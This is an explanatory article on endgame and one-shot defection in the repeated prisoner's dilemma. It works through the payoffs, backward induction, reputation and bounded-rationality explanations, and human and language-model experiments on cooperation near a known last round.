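# Endgame and one-shot defection by AI agents trained in repeated games

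## What are endgame defection and one-shot defection?

Endgame defection is switching from cooperating to defecting in the last round or last few rounds of a game when the player knows when it will end. One-shot defection is defecting against a partner the player meets only once. Both terms belong to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose. Researchers also apply them to artificial agents, including those that have learned to cooperate by playing the same game many times.

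Suppose two such agents play a game of ten rounds. In each round, both choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, and both cooperate for the first nine rounds. If either had defected in one of those rounds, its partner could have punished it in a later round. The partner can't punish a defection in the tenth round, because the game is over. The same is true if an agent plays a single round with a stranger, with no rounds before or after it. An agent that cooperates only because its partner can reward or punish it later has no reason to cooperate in either case.

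### The payoffs of a single round

The game is the prisoner's dilemma. Each cell in the table gives the agent's payoff first and the partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoff of 5 is called the temptation, 3 the reward for mutual cooperation, 1 the punishment for mutual defection, and 0 the sucker's payoff. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these values in his work on the game in the early 1980s, and they remain the common choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

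In a single round, defection gives the agent a higher payoff whatever the partner does. If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is also better on average when the agent is unsure what the partner will do. If the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperation earns 3q on average and defection earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Defection therefore earns 1 + q more, which is between one and two points for any q. An agent that cares only about its own payoff does not need to predict its partner. But if both agents follow this reasoning, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would each get if both cooperated.

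With these values, two players who took turns exploiting each other in a repeated game would each average 2.5 points a round, half of 5 + 0, which is less than the 3 they would each get from steady cooperation. So the two do best together by cooperating in every round.

### How repetition changes the incentive

In a repeated game, the same two players play the same game for several rounds, and each sees what happened in earlier rounds. In a one-shot game, they play only once. Repetition doesn't change the payoffs of each round, but it lets a player's move affect the partner's later moves. This makes reciprocity possible, because a player can make its cooperation depend on whether its partner has cooperated.

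The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Grim trigger, a harsher strategy, also starts by cooperating but defects in every round after the partner's first defection.

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both make it unprofitable to defect in the middle of the ten-round game. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat and the agent defects in round five, then returns to cooperation. The agent earns 5 points in round five but 0 in round six, when the partner copies the defection. Cooperating in both rounds would have earned 6. Against grim trigger, the same defection loses far more. The agent earns 5 points in round five and at most 1 in each of the five remaining rounds, for a total of at most 10, compared with 18 for cooperating to the end.

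In round ten, a lone defection earns 5 points instead of 3, and neither strategy can respond. The defecting agent finishes with 32 points and its partner with 27. If both defect in the last round, each finishes with 28, slightly less than the 30 each would have earned by cooperating throughout. The amount at stake in the last round is therefore small compared with the total.

Reciprocity depends on the partner as well as the agent. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a language model plays ten rounds with these same payoffs against four fixed partners: tit-for-tat, one that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that chooses at random. Only tit-for-tat reacts to what the model does. With the other three, defection yields a higher payoff in every round because the model's choices don't affect the partner's later moves. A player that knew it faced one of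 those three would have no more reason to cooperate in round one than in round ten.

### Known, hidden and indefinite horizons

The horizon of a game is the number of rounds it lasts. Endgame defection depends on what the players know about the horizon, and experiments handle this in three ways.

A game has a known horizon when the players know in advance which round will be the last. By an argument called backward induction, the prospect of defection in that round can undermine cooperation in all the earlier ones.

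In a game with a hidden horizon, the experimenters fix the number of rounds but the players do not know it. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), every game lasts thirty rounds, but the prompt tells the language model only that there is a good chance of another round. Small differences in wording can change which type of horizon a game has. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, ran ten-round games in two versions. They told the models in one version that the game would last exactly ten rounds and in the other that it would last at least ten, so the models knew that round ten was the last only in the first version.

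A game with an indefinite horizon has no fixed last round. After each round, the game continues with a stated probability p, called the continuation probability or the shadow of the future. Some researchers, including Pal and colleagues, instead report the probability that the game stops, which is 1 − p. The game lasts 1/(1 − p) rounds on average, or ten rounds when p = 0.9. When p = 0, the game is one-shot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an everyday example in which customers are said to tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones because they are more likely to return.

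For an indefinite horizon, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses the payoffs above to calculate how high p, the probability of another round, must be for cooperation to do at least as well as defection. If both players use grim trigger, each expects 3/(1 − p) points in total from continued cooperation. A player that instead defects now gets 5 points in this round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation does at least as well when p is 1/2 or more. For example, defection leads by 5.67 points to 5 at p = 0.4, while cooperation leads by 7.5 to 6.5 at p = 0.6.

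Tit-for-tat punishes a defection for only one round, so it needs a longer expected future than grim trigger to keep a partner cooperating. The partner can alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, and this stops being profitable only when p reaches 2/3. Grim trigger can therefore sustain cooperation in games that last at least two rounds on average, and tit-for-tat in games that last at least three. These thresholds assume that players work out the best reply to a known strategy. Whether agents that learn from experience behave the same way has to be tested.

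The distinction between finite and indefinite repetition dates from the game's origin in early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this form one hundred times in a row. In comments on a draft of their report, John Nash pointed out that a game with a fixed number of rounds differs from one that may always continue. He also described the strategy now known as grim trigger and noted that if both players use it in the indefinite game, they are in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

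### What kind of agent is playing

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions followed by higher total reward become more likely. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. An episode is one complete run of the task.

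Garrido-Merchán translates these terms into those of game theory, so that a policy is a strategy, the reward is the payoff, and a one-shot game is an episode with a single step. A ten-round game is then an episode of ten steps. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are policies that need very little memory. Tit-for-tat must remember the partner's last move, and grim trigger must remember whether the partner has ever defected. A policy that receives no information about earlier rounds cannot reciprocate, however long it is trained. An agent also cannot single out the last round for defection unless it can tell from what it observes or remembers that the round is the last.

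A language-model agent is a large language model (a neural network trained on a great deal of text) that chooses actions by writing them. In a repeated game, a program sends the model a prompt with the rules, the payoffs and usually the moves so far. The model replies with its choice, and the program works out the payoffs and includes the new result in the next prompt. The model's weights do not change while it plays, so any information it uses from earlier rounds has to be in the prompt.

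"An AI agent that cooperates in a repeated game" can therefore mean three different kinds of agent, which need to be distinguished.

The question applies most directly to agents trained by reward in repeated games. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained neural networks in a prisoner's dilemma that stopped after each round with probability 0.1. The payoffs were 4, 2, 0 and −2, and some agents received a share of their partner's reward during training. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, also trained agents this way. They had several open language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and used the payoffs to change the models' weights. In both studies the experimenters chose the horizon, the partners and the rewards, so we can tell what the agents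 had a chance to learn.

Other agents gather experience in their prompt. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had language models play a series of games, including three-round prisoner's dilemmas. After each stage, a separate model read the record of play and wrote a short strategic lesson, which the experimenters added to the start of the prompts for the next stage. The players' weights did not change. If this kind of experience affects a last-round decision, it does so through advice the model has just read, and deleting that text would remove its influence.

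Most of the evidence comes from general-purpose language models that were prompted to play, not trained to. The five models in the study by Pal and colleagues, for example, had no training for that experiment's game. Their cooperation may come from descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma in the text they learned from, from human norms in the same text, or from later training to be helpful. Because of the first possibility, Piche and colleagues removed the game's name from their prompts and relabeled the two moves A and B. A general-purpose model's cooperation in a final round is therefore weak evidence about what repeated play under reward teaches an agent.

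The boundaries are not always clear. The agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) learn across episodes by changing their weights, and they learn, among other things, how to adapt to a particular partner within an episode, while their weights stay fixed. For agents like these, "what the agent learned" includes both a lasting disposition and a conclusion the agent has drawn about its partner in the last few rounds.

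### Does the cooperation depend on a future with the partner?

For all three kinds of agent, the question is whether cooperation depends on expecting more rounds with the same partner. Nine rounds of mutual cooperation cannot settle this, because an agent that cooperates only while its partner can retaliate, an agent that copies its partner's last move, and an agent that always cooperates would all produce the same record. Removing future rounds can separate the first agent from the other two. Neither a known final round nor a one-shot meeting has later rounds, and both use the payoffs in the table, so a player that cares only about its own payoff should defect in either.

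Cooperation in a final round can be a response to how the partner has behaved, but cooperation in a one-shot meeting cannot, because the agent has no history with its partner. By the last round of a ten-round game, the agent has seen nine of its partner's moves and may have a policy that responds to them. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in round ten if its partner cooperated in round nine, because it copies the partner's previous move. In a one-shot meeting it has no move to copy, and it cooperates only because its rule is to open with cooperation. A variant that opened with defection would defect against a stranger but still cooperate in round ten with a partner that had cooperated in round nine.

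An agent also needs different information to recognise each situation. To recognise a final round, it must either know the length of the game and keep count, or receive a message that this round is the last. To recognise a one-shot meeting, it must know that no second round will follow, since the first round of a long game has the same payoffs and also has no history. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) uses "one-shot cooperation" for an agent's tendency to cooperate with new partners, but a first move towards a new partner is strictly one-shot only if the partner will never have a chance to respond.

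Some cases fall in between. In a three-agent version of the game, Baker kept one agent out of play until the last step of the episode. Until then, it could watch the other two play each other, and at the last step it was paired with one of them for the first time. The agent had no history or future with this partner, but it had information about how the partner treated others.

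## What does backward induction predict, and which steps can fail?

Backward induction solves a game from its last round to its first, treating later choices as settled at each step. For the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, it predicts that both players defect in every round. Each finishes with 10 points, whereas steady cooperation would have earned each 30. Predicting defection in the last round requires few assumptions, but extending the prediction to the first round requires each player to be certain of a great deal about the other.

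### The premises, from the last round to the first

A player defects in round ten if it cares only about its own total payoff and knows that no round follows. Its beliefs about the partner don't matter, because defection earns more in a single round whatever the partner does.

In round nine, the player's beliefs about its partner do matter, because cooperating could still raise its total score if it made the partner more likely to cooperate in round ten. To rule this out, the player must believe that the partner will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine. It has reason to believe this if it thinks that the partner is self-interested and that the partner knows round ten is the last. Defecting in round nine then earns one or two points more than cooperating and doesn't reduce the player's score in round ten.

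To justify defecting in round eight, the player must expect the partner to defect in round nine, so it must believe that the partner holds the belief just described. Each step back adds another layer of belief about belief, and defection in round one depends on nine layers. Game theorists usually assume all the layers at once, and call this assumption common knowledge of rationality. A rational player in this sense chooses whatever gives it the highest expected payoff given its beliefs. Rationality is common knowledge if both players are rational, both know this, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

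Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) set out this argument in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* before looking for a way around it. They note that both players defect in every round of any Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. They call this result disturbing because people in a great many experiments had cooperated for at least part of the game.

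The best strategy over ten rounds still depends on the partner's strategy, so constant defection is not always best. Against tit-for-tat, it earns only 14 points.

### Unravelling in a ten-round game

Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat for all ten rounds. An agent that always cooperates earns 30 points, and one that defects only in round ten earns 32. Defecting in the last two rounds earns 30, because the partner retaliates in round ten, and defecting in the last three earns 28. A self-interested agent that knew its partner's strategy would therefore defect only in round ten. This is an endgame effect, but cooperation does not unravel into earlier rounds, because tit-for-tat defects only in response to a defection.

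Now suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat through round nine and defects in round ten regardless of what the agent does. The agent earns 28 points if it waits until round ten to defect, and 30 if it defects from round nine. A partner that foresees this does better by also defecting from round nine, and the agent's best reply is then to defect from round eight. The table shows how this reasoning continues back through the earlier rounds.

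| Round in which the partner plans to start defecting | Agent starts in the same round | Agent starts one round earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30 (no defection) | 32 (defects in round 10) |
| 10 | 28 | 30 |
| 9 | 26 | 28 |
| 6 | 20 | 22 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 |

The agent gains two points by moving first in every row, although the totals keep falling. Once both players have made every such move, each earns 10.

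Each step back assumes that the agent is sure of its partner's plan. Suppose the agent reaches round nine unsure whether its partner will defect in round ten or play tit-for-tat to the end. Defecting from round nine earns 30 in either case, while waiting until round ten earns 28 against the planned defection and 32 against tit-for-tat. The agent should therefore wait if it thinks the planned defection is less than 50% likely. Cooperation can also unravel slowly when strategies spread because they have succeeded, rather than because agents reason ahead. In the simulations in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989), partial cooperation could flourish for long periods before cooperation eventually died out.

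### When the players do not know which round is last

With an indefinite horizon, backward induction has no last round to start from. Whether cooperation can survive then depends on p, the probability of another round. Garrido-Merchán's threshold of 1/2 for two players using grim trigger is one case of a general formula: (temptation − reward) / (temptation − punishment), here (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. In an indefinite game, the future looks the same from every round, so p is at least the threshold in all rounds or in none. In a game of exactly ten rounds, the probability of another round is 1 through round nine and 0 in round ten. The condition therefore fails in round ten, and backward induction carries that failure to the earlier rounds.

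A continuation probability p above 0.5 makes cooperation possible but not certain, because both players always defecting is an equilibrium at any p. If a player thinks its partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, grim trigger does at least as well as always defecting only when p is at least 0.6. Game theorists call this stricter value the risk-dominance threshold. Andres describes these two kinds of threshold as the usual ones and proposes another for players who can communicate before they choose.

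Cooperation can also survive in a game with a fixed number of rounds if there is a very small departure from common knowledge of that number, as Abraham Neyman proves in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. Common knowledge means that each player knows the number, knows that the other knows it, and so on. If both players know that there are ten rounds but one is unsure whether the other knows, the layers of belief that carry defection back to round one are incomplete.

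### Doubt about the partner

A player that is unsure of its partner can still reason backward by using probabilities. Rosenthal's *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981) recommends this for games in which players take turns and see every earlier move. The player treats the game as an individual decision problem, assigns a probability to every later choice, and works back from the end.

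The same approach works for the last two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the players have cooperated so far, and the agent believes that the partner plays tit-for-tat with probability q and will otherwise defect in both remaining rounds. The agent can cooperate now and defect in the last round. This earns 3 + 5 = 8 points against tit-for-tat and 0 + 1 = 1 point against the defector, or 1 + 7q on average. Defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6 against tit-for-tat and 1 + 1 = 2 against the defector, or 2 + 4q on average. Cooperation in the next-to-last round therefore pays if

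1 + 7q > 2 + 4q,

which means that q must exceed 1/3. Cooperating in both rounds earns only 6q, which is always less than 1 + 7q. Doubt about the partner gives the agent a reason to cooperate in round nine but none to cooperate in round ten.

When more rounds remain, a much smaller probability can be enough, provided that the partner's punishment lasts. If grim trigger replaces tit-for-tat in this example and n rounds remain, cooperating until the last round beats defecting throughout when q exceeds 1/(2n − 1). This threshold is 1/3 with two rounds left, 1/5 with three and 1/19 with ten. Tit-for-tat does not have this effect because its punishment ends once the agent cooperates again. With three or more rounds left, an agent could defect once, learn from the partner's move which kind of partner it has, and return to cooperation after one round of retaliation. Cooperating immediately beats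 that plan only if q exceeds 1/2.

In both versions, a partner that doesn't reciprocate defects at once, which shows the other player what it is. Kreps and colleagues instead consider a partner that is self-interested and can choose when to reveal this. In their main model, one player, here called the agent, assigns a small probability δ to the partner being able to play only tit-for-tat. Otherwise the partner is rational and cares only about its own payoff. Kreps and colleagues look for a sequential equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, every choice must be the best one from that point on, given the player's beliefs, and players must revise those beliefs by the rules of probability wherever the rules apply.

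In this model, a self-interested partner has a reason to protect its reputation for playing tit-for-tat. If it ever departs from tit-for-tat, its self-interest becomes common knowledge. Backward induction then applies to the rest of the game, and both players defect until the end. If the partner imitates tit-for-tat, the agent can't distinguish it from one that always plays tit-for-tat.

The proof compares what a self-interested partner gains by imitating tit-for-tat with what it gains by defecting. Kreps and colleagues rescale the payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0, mutual cooperation 1, the temptation a > 1 and the exploited player's payoff b < 0. Suppose n rounds remain, the agent cooperated in the last round, and the agent now believes with probability q that the partner is the tit-for-tat type. The agent can earn at least qn + b on average by cooperating until the partner first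 defects and then defecting for good. A partner that imitates tit-for-tat earns nearly as much as the agent, because their totals never differ by more than a − b. A partner that defects earns at most a in the current round and nothing afterwards. Since the gain from imitation grows with n, the self-interested partner imitates tit-for-tat with certainty when enough rounds remain.

The number of rounds in which anyone defects therefore has an upper limit that depends on δ but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs used here (a = 2 and b = −0.5), nobody defects while more than 3 + 6/δ rounds remain, leaving aside any equilibrium that another equilibrium improves on for one player without harming the other. If δ is 0.1, the limit is 63 rounds, so the theorem guarantees cooperation in the first 37 rounds of a 100-round game but does not guarantee any in a ten-round game. Kreps and colleagues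 say that their bounds are loose, and they mention a case in which they would expect defection only in the last round. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that doubt can sustain cooperation than for predicting when defection will begin.

The doubt can also be about what the other player knows. Kreps and colleagues describe a case where the partner is self-interested and the agent almost certainly knows it, but the partner isn't sure that the agent knows. The partner then imitates tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive the agent. The agent acts as if deceived because this also raises its own payoff. They add another layer of belief to the example and get the same behaviour. As long as the partner's self-interest is not common knowledge, both can rationally cooperate until near the end.

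Not every kind of doubt has this effect. Suppose one player may simply like cooperating, so that its payoffs in each round differ from those in the table, while everyone knows the other player has the standard payoffs. Kreps and colleagues find that the only sequential equilibrium is then defection throughout. If each player thinks the other may prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, there is an equilibrium with cooperation until the last few rounds, but there are also equilibria without lasting cooperation. The possibility that a partner reciprocates thus supports cooperation more strongly than the possibility that it likes cooperating. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, later tested the reputation model directly on people.

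### Small gains and limited memory

Two other explanations work even when players know which round is last and have no doubt about their partner's type. Both relax the assumption that a player finds and carries out the best possible strategy.

Roy Radner suggested in 1980 that players may ignore small gains. In an approximate equilibrium, or epsilon-equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its strategy. If both players use grim trigger in the ten-round game, a player's best change is to defect in round ten, which raises its total from 30 to 32, or by 0.2 points a round. In a hundred-round game, the same defection adds only 0.02 points a round. Players that ignore gains of this size can cooperate to the end. The same tolerance prevents unravelling at any other point, because defecting one round before the partner adds only two points in every row of the table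 above.

The gain looks small only from the start of the game, which weakens this explanation. A player in round ten chooses between 3 points and 5. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2002) defines a stricter approximate equilibrium, which measures the gain when the player would depart from its strategy. By that measure, the players can cooperate in round ten only if they are willing to forgo two points in a single round.

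Neyman's explanation assumes that players have limited memory. It treats each player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's action, and the partner's action then determines the next state. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger need two states each. Cooperating with a cooperative partner for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth takes at least ten states, because the partner's moves are all the same and the machine can track the round only through its own states.

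It may still be able to defect in the last round in some other way. With the payoffs used here, a machine with five states can earn 31 points against tit-for-tat, one more than by cooperating throughout. It cooperates for three rounds, defects in round four, cooperates from round five to round nine, and defects again in round ten. Tit-for-tat retaliates in round five, which restarts the machine's count and lets it use the same states again.

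Neyman's theorem applies to more than machines too small to count the rounds. Neyman (1985), in *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, considered machines of limited size in a game of T rounds. Neyman's survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* restates the result. For any whole number k, if both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states and the game is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which the players choose their machines at random and each player's average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from steady cooperation. The upper limit allows machines with far more states than the game has rounds. In the survey's last theorem on finite games, the ordinary equilibria, with defection throughout, return only when the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Neyman (1998), in *Finitely repeated games with finite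 automata*, points out that the players still maximise their payoffs and have complete information about the game.

The result concerns average payoffs in long games, so it does not determine what happens in round ten of a ten-round game. Also, a player that conditions its move on a written statement such as "this is the last round" does not need to count rounds.

### What to infer from an unexpected move

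The explanations so far change a premise of the argument. Some philosophers and game theorists have instead questioned whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

Backward induction predicts that two players with common knowledge of rationality defect in round one. Suppose that one of them cooperates instead. The other expected defection because it believed its partner was rational and reasoned by backward induction, and it must now decide what to expect in the remaining nine rounds. It might conclude that the partner made a slip, or that the partner plays something like tit-for-tat. If it thinks the second explanation is likely enough, it should cooperate. But then a rational player might cooperate in round one to produce this belief, so the prediction of defection in round one may fail.

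Critics including Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, made this objection. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Backward induction in games*, reports their charge that the assumptions needed to defend backward induction are implausible, if not incoherent. Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, argues that a player stays on the predicted path because of what would happen if it left. Leaving would be irrational by the theory's own standard, and other players would be foolish to ignore that evidence of irrationality when planning their response.

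Much of the dispute concerns the centipede game, which Rosenthal introduced. Two players, Ann and Bob, take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann, 1998) analyses a version in which Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 1 if she stops at once. If she passes and Bob stops, she gets 1 and he gets 4. If both pass and Ann then stops, she gets 4 and he gets 3, and the payoffs keep rising in this pattern. Each player does better by stopping just before the other would stop, so backward induction predicts that Ann stops at her first move.

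Binmore points out another equilibrium of the three-move version. Ann still stops at once, but Bob would pass with probability 1/3 if she gave him the chance. With the payoffs above, passing would then earn her 1 point with probability 2/3 and 4 points with probability 1/3. That averages 2 points, the same as she gets by stopping, so passing would be just as rational.

Aumann had already proved, in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games where players move in turn and see all earlier moves. That proof assumes that players would choose rationally even at points they know the game will not reach. Critics reject this assumption, but Aumann considers their objection unsound. His 1998 paper avoids the issue for the centipede game by assuming only that players choose rationally at the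 points they actually reach. Under this assumption, whoever makes the last move the game could reach must stop there. If that were not the first move of the game, the player who moves just before it would know that the other player is about to stop, and would do better by stopping first. So Ann, who moves first, must stop at her first move.

*Substantive rationality and backward induction* (Halpern, 2016) traces part of the disagreement to the phrase "if the player were to reach this point". The philosopher Robert Stalnaker had proved that common knowledge of rationality does not imply the backward-induction outcome, which appeared to contradict Aumann's claim that it does. Halpern shows that the two interpret the phrase differently and builds a model in which both results are true. In *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), Binmore accepted that a suitable reading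 of "knowledge" justifies Aumann's claim.

Aumann's theorems do not apply directly to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players move at once, but a similar argument works there for players in a Nash equilibrium. In the last round in which either player cooperates, a player that cooperates could gain at least one point by defecting instead. It would lose nothing later, because its partner already defects in every remaining round. This argument doesn't depend on what a player would infer from a surprising move, but it assumes that each player correctly anticipates the other's strategy. The critics can reply that common knowledge of rationality doesn't by itself ensure this.

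The outcome of this dispute matters less than it may seem for agents with imperfect knowledge of each other. Aumann's 1998 theorem requires knowledge that is absolutely certain, which is a stronger condition than belief with probability 1. Kreps and colleagues show that even a small doubt about the other player can support substantial cooperation. The last round isn't in dispute, because the players have no later moves to interpret.

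### Predictions for the last round, earlier rounds and a one-shot game

The table gives the prediction of each theory for players that care only about their own payoffs.

| Theory | Known last round | Earlier rounds | One-shot game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward induction with common knowledge of rationality | Defection | Defection | Defection |
| Doubt about the partner's type (Kreps and colleagues) | Defection | Cooperation until near the end, if the game is long enough | Defection |
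| Approximate equilibrium (Radner) | Cooperation possible | Cooperation possible | Cooperation only if players ignore a gain of two points |
| Limited memory (Neyman) | Not settled by the theorem | Mostly cooperation possible in long games | Defection |
| Changed beliefs after an unexpected move (Pettit and Sugden; Binmore) | Defection | Cooperation possible | Defection |
| Indefinite horizon with p of at least 0.5 | No known last round | Cooperation possible | Defection |

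A one-shot game has no later rounds in which a reputation could help, and a machine needs only one state to defect in it, so limiting the number of states doesn't prevent defection. Of the explanations here, only approximate equilibrium could allow cooperation, and it would need a much higher tolerance than in the repeated game. Players that ignore gains averaging 0.2 points a round can cooperate through all ten rounds of the repeated game, but they would have to ignore a gain of 2 points to cooperate in the one-shot game.

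The round in which an agent starts to defect is a poor measure of how selfish it is. A self-interested agent may cooperate until round nine because it expects its partner to reciprocate, while an equally self-interested agent that expects less reciprocation may defect from round one. Both should defect in round ten if they know it is the last.

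## How do people behave as a known end approaches?

In most experiments with ten-round games, people who have had some practice cooperate at first and defect near the end. Some researchers found that with further practice people defect earlier and earlier, in line with the unravelling argument, while others found that people learn to cooperate for longer.

### Two early experiments with opposite results

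In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 first-year economics and business students at the University of Bielefeld play 25 games of ten rounds each. The students sat in separate rooms, gave their choices over an intercom and changed partners after every game. Mutual cooperation paid each player 60 pfennigs and mutual defection paid each 10. If only one player defected, the defector earned 145 and the cooperator lost 50. The students also stated what they expected their partners to do and wrote down their reasons for each choice.

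Players in Selten and Stoecker's experiment had to learn to cooperate before an endgame effect could appear. Selten and Stoecker counted a game as cooperative if both players cooperated for at least the first four rounds and, after the first defection by either, both defected to the end. Only 18% of the first five games met this definition, compared with 96% of the last five. They took this slow start as evidence against the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, which predicts cooperation followed by defection even in people's first game.

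Once the students had learned the pattern, they began to defect earlier. The average round in which they intended to first defect fell from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the last, counting students who never intended to defect as round 11. The average fell in all six groups, but by different amounts, and in the last game the group averages ranged from 5.5 to 9.0.

These figures are partly estimates, because a student's plan could not be observed if the partner defected first. This happened in 198 of 621 cases. Selten and Stoecker inferred the plan from the student's written reasons in 84 of them, and from stated expectations and earlier behaviour in the other 114. The average also leaves out games without an endgame effect, so it does not cover exactly the same people each time. That is unlikely to explain the whole shift, since from the thirteenth stage onwards at least 16 of the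 18 games played at each stage had an endgame effect.

Selten and Stoecker explained the shift with a learning rule. A player whose partner defected first may plan to defect one round earlier in the next game. A player who defected in the same round as the partner may do the same, but is less likely to. A player who defected first can't tell how much longer the partner would have cooperated, so may wait one round longer next time. Because the rule allows movement in both directions, defection need not spread all the way to round one. They left open whether cooperation would eventually disappear.

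Andreoni and Miller found that people defected later in a game as they gained experience. In one version of their experiment, 14 people played 20 ten-round games, again with a new partner for each game. The average first defection came in round 1.5 of the first game and round 5.5 of the last. First-round cooperation rose from 36% to 86%, while last-round cooperation fell from 14% to zero.

In a second version, people played 200 one-shot games with changing partners. In two others, they played ten-round games in which the chance that their partner was a computer playing tit-for-tat was 50% in one version and 0.1% in the other. People cooperated most when the computer was a likely partner and least in the one-shot games. This supports the reputation model, in which the belief that a partner may reciprocate makes early cooperation worthwhile. Andreoni and Miller also saw signs of what they called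 homemade altruism, a tendency to cooperate that people bring from outside the laboratory.

### Why the first defection can move in either direction

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explained how both results could be right. They reanalysed the raw data from five earlier experiments, including Andreoni and Miller's, which had 340 participants in total, and ran a new experiment.

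Their explanation depends on threshold strategies. A player with a threshold of round eight cooperates through round seven and defects from round eight onwards. If either player defects sooner, that first player defects for the rest of the game. Always defecting is a threshold strategy with a threshold of round one, and grim trigger is one with a threshold beyond the last round. The best reply to a partner with a known threshold is to start defecting one round before it, which drives unravelling.

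Beginners often defect early, return to cooperation and then defect again, rather than following a threshold strategy. In the earlier experiments, a threshold strategy fitted 52% of play in the first game and 79% in the last. In the new experiment, the share rose from 60% to 85%.

As people learn to use thresholds, they stop defecting early by mistake. Suppose a player plans to defect from round five onward but follows the plan only 60% of the time. Some of the mistakes are defections before round five, so the average first defection comes earlier than planned. With practice the mistakes stop and the average moves later, even though the player's plan is no more cooperative than before.

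Embrey and colleagues also measured the last round in which a player cooperated. For a player using a threshold strategy, this is the round before the first defection. In the version of their experiment with the most cooperation, the average first defection initially moved later while the last cooperation moved earlier, and the two gradually converged. Among pairs who cooperated in round one, the first defection moved earlier throughout. Apart from round one, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved earlier by about one round for every ten games played.

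They found a similar pattern in Andreoni and Miller's data, where last-round cooperation fell quickly and cooperation in earlier rounds rose before it fell. The two early experiments therefore conflict less than they seem to. Andreoni and Miller averaged over people who were still learning to cooperate, while Selten and Stoecker measured the shift only from the thirteenth game, when nearly all their students had learned to do so.

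### Payoffs and the length of the game

How much people cooperate, and how quickly cooperation unravels, depends on the payoffs and the number of rounds. Embrey and colleagues combined the two in a single number. Suppose a player thinks that the partner will either play grim trigger or always defect. The number is the probability of grim trigger at which playing grim trigger earns as much as always defecting. It equals

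ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g),

where H is the number of rounds, g is the gain from defecting against a cooperator and ℓ is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both g and ℓ are multiples of what the players gain by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5. The required probability is then 100% in a two-round game, 20% in a four-round game and about 6% in a ten-round game. It falls because extra rounds add to the rewards of mutual cooperation, while a player using grim trigger can be exploited only once.

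In the new experiment, undergraduates at New York University played 20 or 30 games, each with a randomly chosen partner. Each game lasted four or eight rounds. In every game, mutual cooperation paid 51 and mutual defection 39. When only one player defected, the defector earned 63 and the cooperator 22 in the "easy" games, and 87 and 5 in the "difficult" ones. The table compares the first 15 games with the later ones.

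| Version | Required probability of grim trigger | First-round cooperation | Last-round cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% → 20% | 4% → 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% → 57% | 8% → 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% → 45% | 10% → 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% → 88% | 9% → 3% |

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the two middle versions would have the same required probability. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them in either half of the experiment, even though backward induction takes twice as many steps in the longer game. This counts against the common view that people cooperate more in long games because they can't reason back through so many rounds. The longer game seems to encourage cooperation mainly by making it more valuable.

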